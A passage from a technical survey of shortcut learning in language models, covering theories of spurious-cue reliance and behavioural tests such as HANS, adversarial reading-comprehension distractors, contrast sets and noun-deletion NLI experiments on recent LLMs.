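*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a related case mathematically. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, while a spurious feature predicts it through a simple linear rule. In a two-layer network, the spurious feature competes with the correct rule and eventually suppresses it. This resembles NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences combine, but the model can use the cue "not" without combining them. However,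 a two-layer network is far simpler than BERT, a deep transformer network that relates every word of its input to the others.

### The preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, ran an experiment very similar to the worked example. They used 1,000 training examples, with a core feature that was always right and a cue that was right 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test data. They multiplied the cue by ten so that the model would learn it faster, and added 298 features of random noise.

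A linear model could have reached 100% test accuracy by using the core feature alone. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it fitted every training example, but its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the cue agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it disagreed.

Puli and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The margin of an example is $y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output, and it is positive when the model is right. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margins grow, so training continues to increase them even after the model has labelled every example correctly. For a linear model on data that it can fit perfectly, gradient descent then approaches the direction of the solution to

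$$\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^{\top} x_i \geq 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the cue is ten times as large as the core feature, a weight of 0.1 on the cue adds as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The cue gives the wrong answer for the exceptions, but the model can correct these with small weights on the noise features. Each example has its own pattern of noise, so the corrections hardly affect the others. They don't help with new exceptions, which have different noise.

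Puli and colleagues proved that the solution depends more on the cue than on the core feature if exceptions are rare, the cue is large enough and there are enough noise features. They also designed losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large, which encourages equal margins for all examples. In their linear task, only the core feature can produce equal margins, because the cue raises the margin for some examples and lowers it for others.

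CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. The label correlates with mentions of groups such as religions and ethnicities. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to between 67.8% and 69.9% with these losses. This is encouraging evidence from text, but the theory assumes that a core feature determines every label, which is doubtful for toxicity because readers often disagree about it.

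Training settings can also limit the margins. In a task on hair colour, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the penalty on large weights altered worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of these settings make training too unstable to maximise the margins. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to less reliance on cues.

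### Memorising the exceptions

A model with more parameters can memorise the exceptions more easily. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied overparameterised networks, which have more than enough parameters to fit all the training data. They gave examples from rare groups extra weight in the loss, a standard method for improving worst-group accuracy. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people were men. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks fitted every training example and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%.

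Sagawa and colleagues argue that training leads such networks to the solution that requires the least memorisation. In the worked example, the core feature was always right, so a model that used it would have nothing to memorise. Suppose instead that the model could identify the core feature correctly in only 800 of the 1,000 examples. It would have to memorise 200 examples if it used the core feature, but only the 100 exceptions if it used the cue.

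They proved a version of this for linear models. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ the size of the noise that the model can use for memorising. For some positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, there is a solution based on the cue, and there are limits on every solution based on the core feature, such that

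$$\|w_{\text{cue}}\|^2 \leq \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \geq \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

The weights needed to use the cue grow with the number of exceptions, while those needed to use the core feature grow with the whole dataset. If exceptions are rare enough, using the cue requires smaller weights, which training favours. In simulations, making the network larger no longer worsened performance on the worst group when the groups were the same size, or when the cue was noisy enough compared with the core feature.

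This suggests deleting examples that agree with the cue, which makes it easier for the model to use the core feature. For the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training data, with equal numbers from each group. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data, and its average error was about the same. Giving rare examples extra weight doesn't have this effect in a model that can fit all the training data, because the model approaches the same large-margin solution with or without the extra weight.

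### Where the explanations conflict

In all of these explanations, the model learns the cue, and training then does too little to teach it the core feature. The explanations give different reasons for this. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias explains only which feature the model learns first, and that it can't distinguish the two features in their experiment because both are linear. That objection seems a little too strong, since multiplying the cue by ten gives it the same kind of head start as simplicity would.

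Puli and colleagues also show that their linear experiment violates an assumption in the theory of gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues derived a penalty on large outputs from that theory. The penalty still works in the experiment, and Puli and colleagues explain this by its effect on the margins. The improvement on Colored MNIST therefore doesn't show which theory is right.

Overparameterisation cannot be the whole cause either. Puli's linear model had 300 parameters for 1,000 examples and still relied on the cue. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks did worse than smaller ones only when training gave extra weight to rare groups. With ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

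Most of these experiments used artificial data or images, and CivilComments is the only text dataset among them. The 2019 experiment by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues provides some indirect evidence from language. BERT fitted the MultiNLI training examples of its worst group almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. One would expect this if BERT had memorised many of the exceptions, but the experiment did not test that directly.

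### Extractability in language models

A pre-trained language model already represents many features before fine-tuning. Researchers can detect them with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature, such as a word's grammatical role, from the model's internal representations. Probes detect a great deal of grammatical information in models that still use superficial cues after fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this apparent contradiction in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*.

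They hypothesise that a model's use of a feature depends on its extractability (how easily a probe can recover it after pre-training) and on the evidence in the fine-tuning data that it predicts the label better than a competing feature. A model may represent both negation and the relation between two sentences, but use negation because it is easier to extract and few fine-tuning examples contradict it. If the hypothesis is right, making the core feature easier to extract, or adding examples where the cue predicts the wrong label, should make the model more likely to use the core feature.

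*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes those experiments as confirming that these two factors predict a feature's influence. It finds a similar bias when training rewards a model's outputs instead of giving it correct labels. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that the idea of extractability is not straightforward to apply to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

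### What pre-training changes

Pre-training can help a model learn from a small number of exceptions. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) examined how NLI models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. Of the about 393,000 training examples in MultiNLI, only 727 are exceptions in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail it. They trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose this shortcut.

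| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

To test whether the improvement depended on the exceptions, they removed non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. When they removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. Pre-training had therefore made the few exceptions much more useful, but it had not taught these models to avoid the shortcut without them.

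The exceptions also took longer to learn, as expected from the worked example. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after three to five passes through the training data. Its accuracy on new exceptions kept improving until about the tenth pass, and its loss on the exceptions in the training data took more than 15 passes to approach zero. An earlier study that fine-tuned BERT-base for less time reported only 53.8% accuracy on HANS. Stopping training when average accuracy levels off can leave a model with a shortcut that further training would have weakened.

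The number of exceptions a model needs depends on how difficult they are. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise questions with the same meaning, using data in which two questions made of the same words had the same meaning in all but 247 cases. On a test of pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", the pre-trained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, about the same as BERT without pre-training (40.6%). When trained directly on nearly 12,000 examples of each kind, models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on the reordered questions. This fits the extractability hypothesis, since a model should need more evidence to learn a feature that is harder to extract.

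Larger models did better on HANS, whereas larger networks did worse in the image experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Tu's models were pre-trained and learned from the ordinary average loss, while the image experiments gave rare groups extra weight. Still, we can't assume from the image experiments that larger language models rely more on cues.

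Pre-training can also change which features a model prefers. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) created MSGS, a set of 20 artificial tasks that researchers have since used to test a method for correcting models. In each task, a linguistic feature and a surface feature predict the training labels equally well. For instance, all positive sentences might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while negative ones have neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the model's predictions show which one it has learned to use.

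The researchers pre-trained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion. Most of the models had learned to represent grammar, and could learn the linguistic features when no surface feature was available. But when both were available, only RoBERTa-base consistently tended to use the linguistic one, and even it often chose the surface feature.

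A few exceptions in the training data could change a model's preference for the cue. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with sentences in which only the linguistic feature gave the right label. Models pre-trained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic feature at between 0.1% and 0.3% exceptions. Models pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pre-trained on 1 million never fully switched. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 exceptions among 10,000 examples.

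Most models ignored sentence length even when the training data contained no exceptions, but they strongly favoured capitalisation when it was available. RoBERTa-base can sometimes use the core feature even with no exceptions in the training data, which Tu's experiments on HANS might seem to rule out. The difference may lie in the tasks, since recognising the form of a verb is much easier than judging entailment, which combines grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data before they favour such complex features, and note that RoBERTa-base still adopts surface rules in NLI.

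## How can tests show that a model uses a cue?

Behavioural tests check for shortcuts using only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers choose inputs where a cue points to the wrong answer, then check which answer the model gives. Word counts in the training data can't replace this step, because a model may not use a cue that is strong in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that RoBERTa did not use some contradiction cues in MultiNLI that BERT used.

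The best-known tests date from 2017 to 2020, and the models that failed them are now outdated. The tests still matter because researchers use the same methods today, and the results are easy to overinterpret.

### Classifiers that see only part of the input

If a hypothesis-only classifier succeeds on an NLI dataset, a model could solve much of that dataset without the premise. People often take this success as evidence that ordinary NLI models ignore the premise, but the classifier is a separate model trained only on hypotheses, so its success doesn't show what a model with access to both sentences does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the classifier to a person who has to learn a task from examples with the relevant context missing. That person must rely on the artefacts, but might have learned the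 task properly from complete examples. The classifier's success also doesn't reveal which cues it used, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out.

Deleting the premise from an ordinary NLI model's input doesn't establish whether the model uses a cue in the hypothesis either. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the model wasn't trained on such inputs, so the missing text itself may affect its answer.

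In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI that no partial-input classifier can solve, even though every example contains a cue. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D, and contradiction if it contained F. The other code words worked in the same way, so neither sentence alone was enough to determine the label. A model given both sentences could get every label right from the code words, without understanding the sentences.

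They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis was right on 70.1% of the test pairs. When it was also given the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, which means it correctly classified about 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. One of these was the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". In the training data, children who appear with a camera are usually smiling, so "crying" tends to be a contradiction.

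### HANS

To test whether a full NLI model uses a suspected shortcut, researchers can write premise-hypothesis pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests three heuristics this way. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete phrase or clause within it.

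All three heuristics work well on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. (Tu and colleagues counted more exceptions, apparently with a different definition.) In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a separate rule about negation and still use the overlap heuristic everywhere else.

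The test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs, which a program generated from templates. For each heuristic, 5,000 pairs are entailments, so the heuristic gives the right answer, and 5,000 are not, so it gives the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS.

| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is wrong |
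|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100% in the first column of results and 0% in the second, for an average of 50%. A model that averages slightly above 50% on HANS could therefore still be relying almost completely on the heuristics.

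BERT might also have failed because the sentences are difficult. To check this, McCoy and colleagues gave samples of HANS to people. Three linguists averaged 97%. A group of 95 crowd workers averaged 76%, after the researchers excluded 105 others who got simple control questions wrong. The workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their mistakes, unlike BERT's, don't follow the heuristics.

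Another possible explanation is that BERT cannot represent the grammar involved. It scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet earlier work had found that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS. BERT could evidently learn the distinctions, but it had not learned to apply them from MultiNLI alone.

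The retrained BERT may have partly memorised the templates. The researchers left some sentence types out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It did well on some, but scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, probably because the only passives in the added data were non-entailments. On the comparisons by Dasgupta and colleagues, which use different words and grammar, training on the HANS-like data raised accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

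BERT followed the heuristics inconsistently even before the extra training. It recognised about half the time that "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not entail "The senators ran". HANS is therefore strong evidence of a tendency in BERT's behaviour, but can't show that BERT contains anything like these three rules.

Tu and colleagues showed that later models did better on HANS. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which RoBERTa-base outperformed BERT-base by around 20%. All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the much larger models in use today.

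### Distracting sentences

In reading comprehension, a likely shortcut is to look for a sentence that resembles the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this with SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from its paragraph. They ended a paragraph with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

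The AddSent method starts by changing the question. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. A program then picks a fake answer of the right type and combines it with the changed question to make a statement, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject sentences that contradict the true answer. This leaves up to five versions, and AddSent uses the one that produces the model's worst answer.

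Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Part of the human drop comes from selecting the worst of several attempts, since people occasionally make mistakes on any paragraph. With a single distractor chosen at random, people scored 89.2. The best version of BiDAF, one of the main models in the study, scored 46.9, down from 80.0 on the original paragraphs.

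The wrong answers are more informative than the size of the drop. When Jia and Liang's four main models answered a question correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. This would be expected if the models were matching words in the question to words in the paragraph.

But some of the models' weakness must come from a general sensitivity to odd text rather than from word matching. Jia and Liang also searched for ten-word strings that would mislead a model, without trying to make them grammatical. Even when they used only common English words and did not deliberately include words from the question, the average score of the four models fell from 75.7 to 46.1.

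Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distractors, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It seems to have learned new shortcuts, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting the usual fake answers.

A better score on such a test can also come from better general performance. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* reported in 2019 that a BERT model achieved its best results on Jia and Liang's test, but attributed this largely to the model's high accuracy on ordinary questions. Comparing scores with and without the distractor is therefore more useful than comparing models on the distractor test alone.

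### Balancing the cues in an argument task

If researchers know where a cue is, they can make it useless by pairing it equally often with each answer. Niven and Kao (2019) did this in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* for a task in which a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose the warrant, the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

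The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77% on the test set, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task requires knowledge of the world that the examples don't provide. They found that the word "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples, and that this warrant was correct 61% of the time. In the test set, it was correct only 52% of the time, so "not" alone could not explain BERT's result. Other words, such as "is", "do" and "are", were also somewhat predictive of the correct warrant.

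Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, and the best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They added these gains to the 71% to account for the full model's 77%. This calculation is weak because the scores come from separately trained models and, as with hypothesis-only classifiers, a warrant-only model's success doesn't show how the full model works.

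The balanced test is much more convincing. It adds a copy of each example with the opposite claim, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, when the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so a model that chooses between warrants without using the claim will get exactly half the answers right. BERT's best run scored 53%, and its average was 50%.

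Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". The conclusion seems fair for this dataset, but BERT had only 1,210 training examples, and five of the 20 original runs failed to learn even those properly. The result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from more or better data. Balancing the warrants also left other cues intact. When the researchers trained BERT on data with the negated claims, it again scored above chance, which they attributed to patterns involving both the claim and the warrant.

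### Counterfactual edits and contrast sets

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of a text and leaves the rest as it was. Because the two versions are nearly identical, differences in topic or difficulty are less likely to explain a difference in the model's answers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs. The workers had to make a different label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One of the edited pairs was:

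| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | Contradiction |
| **Edited** | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man wears glasses. | Entailment |

This edit would not expose a negation shortcut. It removes the word "no" and the contradiction together, so a model that associates "no" with contradiction could label both versions correctly. A better test would keep the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" and change the premise to describe a man without glasses. The correct label would then be entailment, even though the hypothesis would still contain "no".

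Workers also edited premises in this way. BERT fine-tuned on the original SNLI pairs lost more than 30 points of accuracy when Kaushik and colleagues tested it on these edited pairs. This drop suggests that the model often relied on the hypothesis alone.

Some of the drop may come from the edits themselves. An older type of network trained on original film reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on edited ones. When trained on edited reviews instead, it scored 89.1% on edited reviews and 62.5% on originals. If editing had only removed the misleading cues, the network trained on edited reviews should have done well on both. The edited reviews seem to have contained cues of their own, as Gardner and colleagues later confirmed by counting words.

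*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gives a stricter way to score edited examples. Let $x$ be a text and $d$ a measure of the distance between texts. A contrast set $C(x)$ is a sample of texts $x'$, with their correct labels $y'$, that lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

$$C(x) \subseteq \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}.$$

A model is consistent on a set only if it labels every text in it correctly. Suppose each set contains an original and one edited version with a different label. A model that relies entirely on a cue that the edits don't change will give both texts the same label. It may score 50% on average, but its consistency will be zero. A model that correctly labels 80% of the originals and 80% of the edited versions could be consistent on as few as 60% of the sets.

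An edit can also change the cue without changing the correct answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this to models that judge where an AI agent made a mistake. The researchers move one cue in the record of the agent's actions but leave the mistake where it was, so any change in the judgement must come from the cue. They also measure accuracy, since moving a cue can confuse a model even if its answer doesn't move with the cue.

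### Do NLI models ignore the premise?

Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises to test whether RoBERTa really ignores them. They chose 300 SNLI test pairs that either a hypothesis-only classifier or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, so most had strong cues. They then rewrote each premise so that a different label applied. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

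A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it could not be right both times. RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, correctly labelled between 76% and 90% of the edited pairs for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. Its average was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. RoBERTa also scored about 75% on 300 edited examples from a related task, in which the model must decide whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

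Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that RoBERTa had learned to use the premise despite the artefacts in its training data. The results support this, but the model may still have relied partly on cues. The 42% figure is particularly low, and in the related task the model confidently kept its old answer on a group of examples, which the researchers attributed to strong cues.

Elazar and colleagues automated this kind of test to apply it to ten datasets. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with one from another randomly chosen example, and measured how often the model's answer changed. The two sentences in a new pair are usually unrelated, so the correct label is neutral. In a manual check of 50 new examples from each dataset, the original label was no longer correct in 92% to 100% of cases.

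They found that how much a model relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset, so we can't say in general that models ignore the premise or that they use it. GPT-3, an early large language model, became less sensitive to the change when its prompt included more worked examples, although its test accuracy improved. Passing this test is only weak evidence of understanding, because a model could pass by noticing that two sentences share no topic and still use the overlap heuristic whenever they share one.

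### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Some shortcuts lead a model to treat groups of people differently. Mentions of religions and ethnicities correlate with toxicity in CivilComments, so a classifier may learn to treat these mentions as a sign of toxicity. It could then flag a harmless sentence such as "I am a Muslim and I teach maths", and a website that used the classifier to protect members of these groups would remove their comments.

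The CivilComments dataset can be used to test whether a model relies on a cue by measuring worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The version that Ravuru and Srivastava use has about 269,000 training comments and records whether each comment mentions any of eight demographic identities. Combining each identity with the two labels, toxic and non-toxic, gives 16 groups. A model that treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity should do badly on non-toxic comments that mention it.

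As with MultiNLI, a low score could also mean that some groups are harder to judge. Researchers can test for the shortcut more directly by replacing only the identity term in a comment. Kaushik and colleagues describe earlier work in which a program swapped gendered words, so that "the doctor ran because he is late" became "the doctor ran because she is late". If a toxicity score changes after the swap, the changed word must be responsible. However, the swap has to leave the correct label unchanged, which is less certain for comments that refer to stereotypes or a group's history.

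Each of these tests covers only the cues that someone chose to examine. CivilComments can reveal unequal treatment of its eight identities but not of others, and HANS did not help find the link between "camera" and "crying". Feng and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every shortcut a model could use. They argue that anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

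## Do current large language models still use such cues?

Large language models still use misleading cues in many of the settings where researchers have looked for them. Most of the evidence comes from open models and from commercial models released between 2024 and early 2026, and only a few tests cover stronger models. The cues can come from pre-training, later training on instructions and preferences, or the prompt.

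### NLI without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether eight large language models could still label NLI pairs when the words a person would need were removed. Their main test deletes every noun from both sentences. The hypothesis about the bamboo seller, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", would become "A is not taking for any of her". A person can hardly judge the shortened sentence, but it still contains the word "not".

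To compare models with different starting scores, they measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each model retained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}.$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on ordinary pairs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the accuracy on altered pairs, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is one third for three labels. $R$ is 100 if accuracy is the same on altered pairs and 0 if it falls to chance. For example, RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI scores 87.8% on ordinary pairs and 72.8% on pairs without nouns, so $R = 100 \times (72.8 - 33.3)/(87.8 - 33.3) \approx 72$.

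Raw accuracy can be misleading here because large language models often default to a single answer when the input is strange. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs. When the researchers could get a score for each possible answer, they subtracted that answer's average score over all pairs before choosing the highest. This correction raised DeepSeek's $R$ on MNLI from 22 to 49.

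Seven of the eight models answered without reasoning first. These seven and RoBERTa retained between 36% and 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a model. The lowest MNLI figure, 36% for Mistral Large 3, may be too low because the model did not provide the scores needed for the correction.

### Memorisation or shortcuts?

MNLI has been public for years, so a large language model may have seen its test pairs during pre-training and recognise them even without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested for this in several ways. They hid one word of a pair and had Qwen3.8-27B predict it. When the word didn't appear elsewhere in the pair, the model predicted it correctly 29% of the time on MNLI and 27% to 34% of the time on the three rounds of ANLI. They also measured the probability a model gives to the least likely words of a text,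 which tends to be higher for text seen in training. For OLMo 3 32B, this measure was highest on the first two rounds of ANLI.

OLMo's pre-training data is public, so the researchers could also search an earlier version of it for 13-word sequences from the datasets. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from the first two rounds of ANLI, compared with 21% of MNLI's. The ANLI rates are probably higher because those premises come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

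If memorisation helped, pairs with premises in the training data should lose less accuracy when words are missing. Only seven of 80 such comparisons with the open models showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and the average difference was −0.8 points. However, searching the training data for premises misses paraphrased copies, and nobody outside the companies knows what the commercial models trained on.

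New test items provide stronger evidence. Two models that were not tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. For one set, the prompts included MNLI's instructions and some of its examples; for the other, they prohibited well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those for which the volunteers agreed with the intended label and reported no problem. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid known cues, plus 52 pairs made from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the first set and 41.9% on the second, so the prompts had removed most of the cues it could use.

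The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each model retained without nouns.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style | New items without its cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
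| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

No model could have memorised the new items, yet all eight retained more accuracy on those in MNLI's style. Within that set, the models lost 11 to 28 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others. Memorisation therefore isn't needed to explain the high MNLI figures. However, some of the gaps in the table are small, and the eight results aren't independent because all the models answered the same items. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, and most items had only one annotator. On MNLI itself, only Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models clearly lost less accuracy on pairs that the classifier could solve from the hypothesis.

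In another test, the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, which deleted "not" along with other function words. The order then reversed, with the seven models retaining 42% to 59% on the items in MNLI's style and 62% to 74% on the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as further evidence that the models had used cues in the function words. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because deleting "not" can change the correct answer. The bamboo hypothesis would become "woman is taking money sticks", which no longer contradicts the premise. Negation words occur in 39% of the contradictions written in MNLI's style and in none of those written without cues, so even a model that used no shortcuts should lose more on the first set.

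With complete sentences, all eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the items without MNLI's cues, so they evidently don't need the cues to label such pairs correctly. Deleting the nouns leaves a model with little to use besides the cues. The experiment therefore shows that these models can exploit the cues, but not how much they rely on them when the sentences are intact.

$R$ can also be high because a model learned the answers in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran similar tests on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, five models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes/no questions. A simple classifier could not predict the answers from the wording of the questions, so the models had most likely learned them already.

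### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

The grammar of an instruction can also serve as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a dataset. If questions about geography usually follow one pattern, a model might learn to give a geographical answer to anything with that pattern. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

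The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. The wording was deliberately neutral, so the country template stated only that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They tested each model on facts in their usual template and in a template from another subject area. They also varied the wording by substituting synonyms, antonyms or random words with the same parts of speech, or by paraphrasing the sentence with different grammar. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-following versions of OLMo-2, first in the usual template and then in the other one.

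| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

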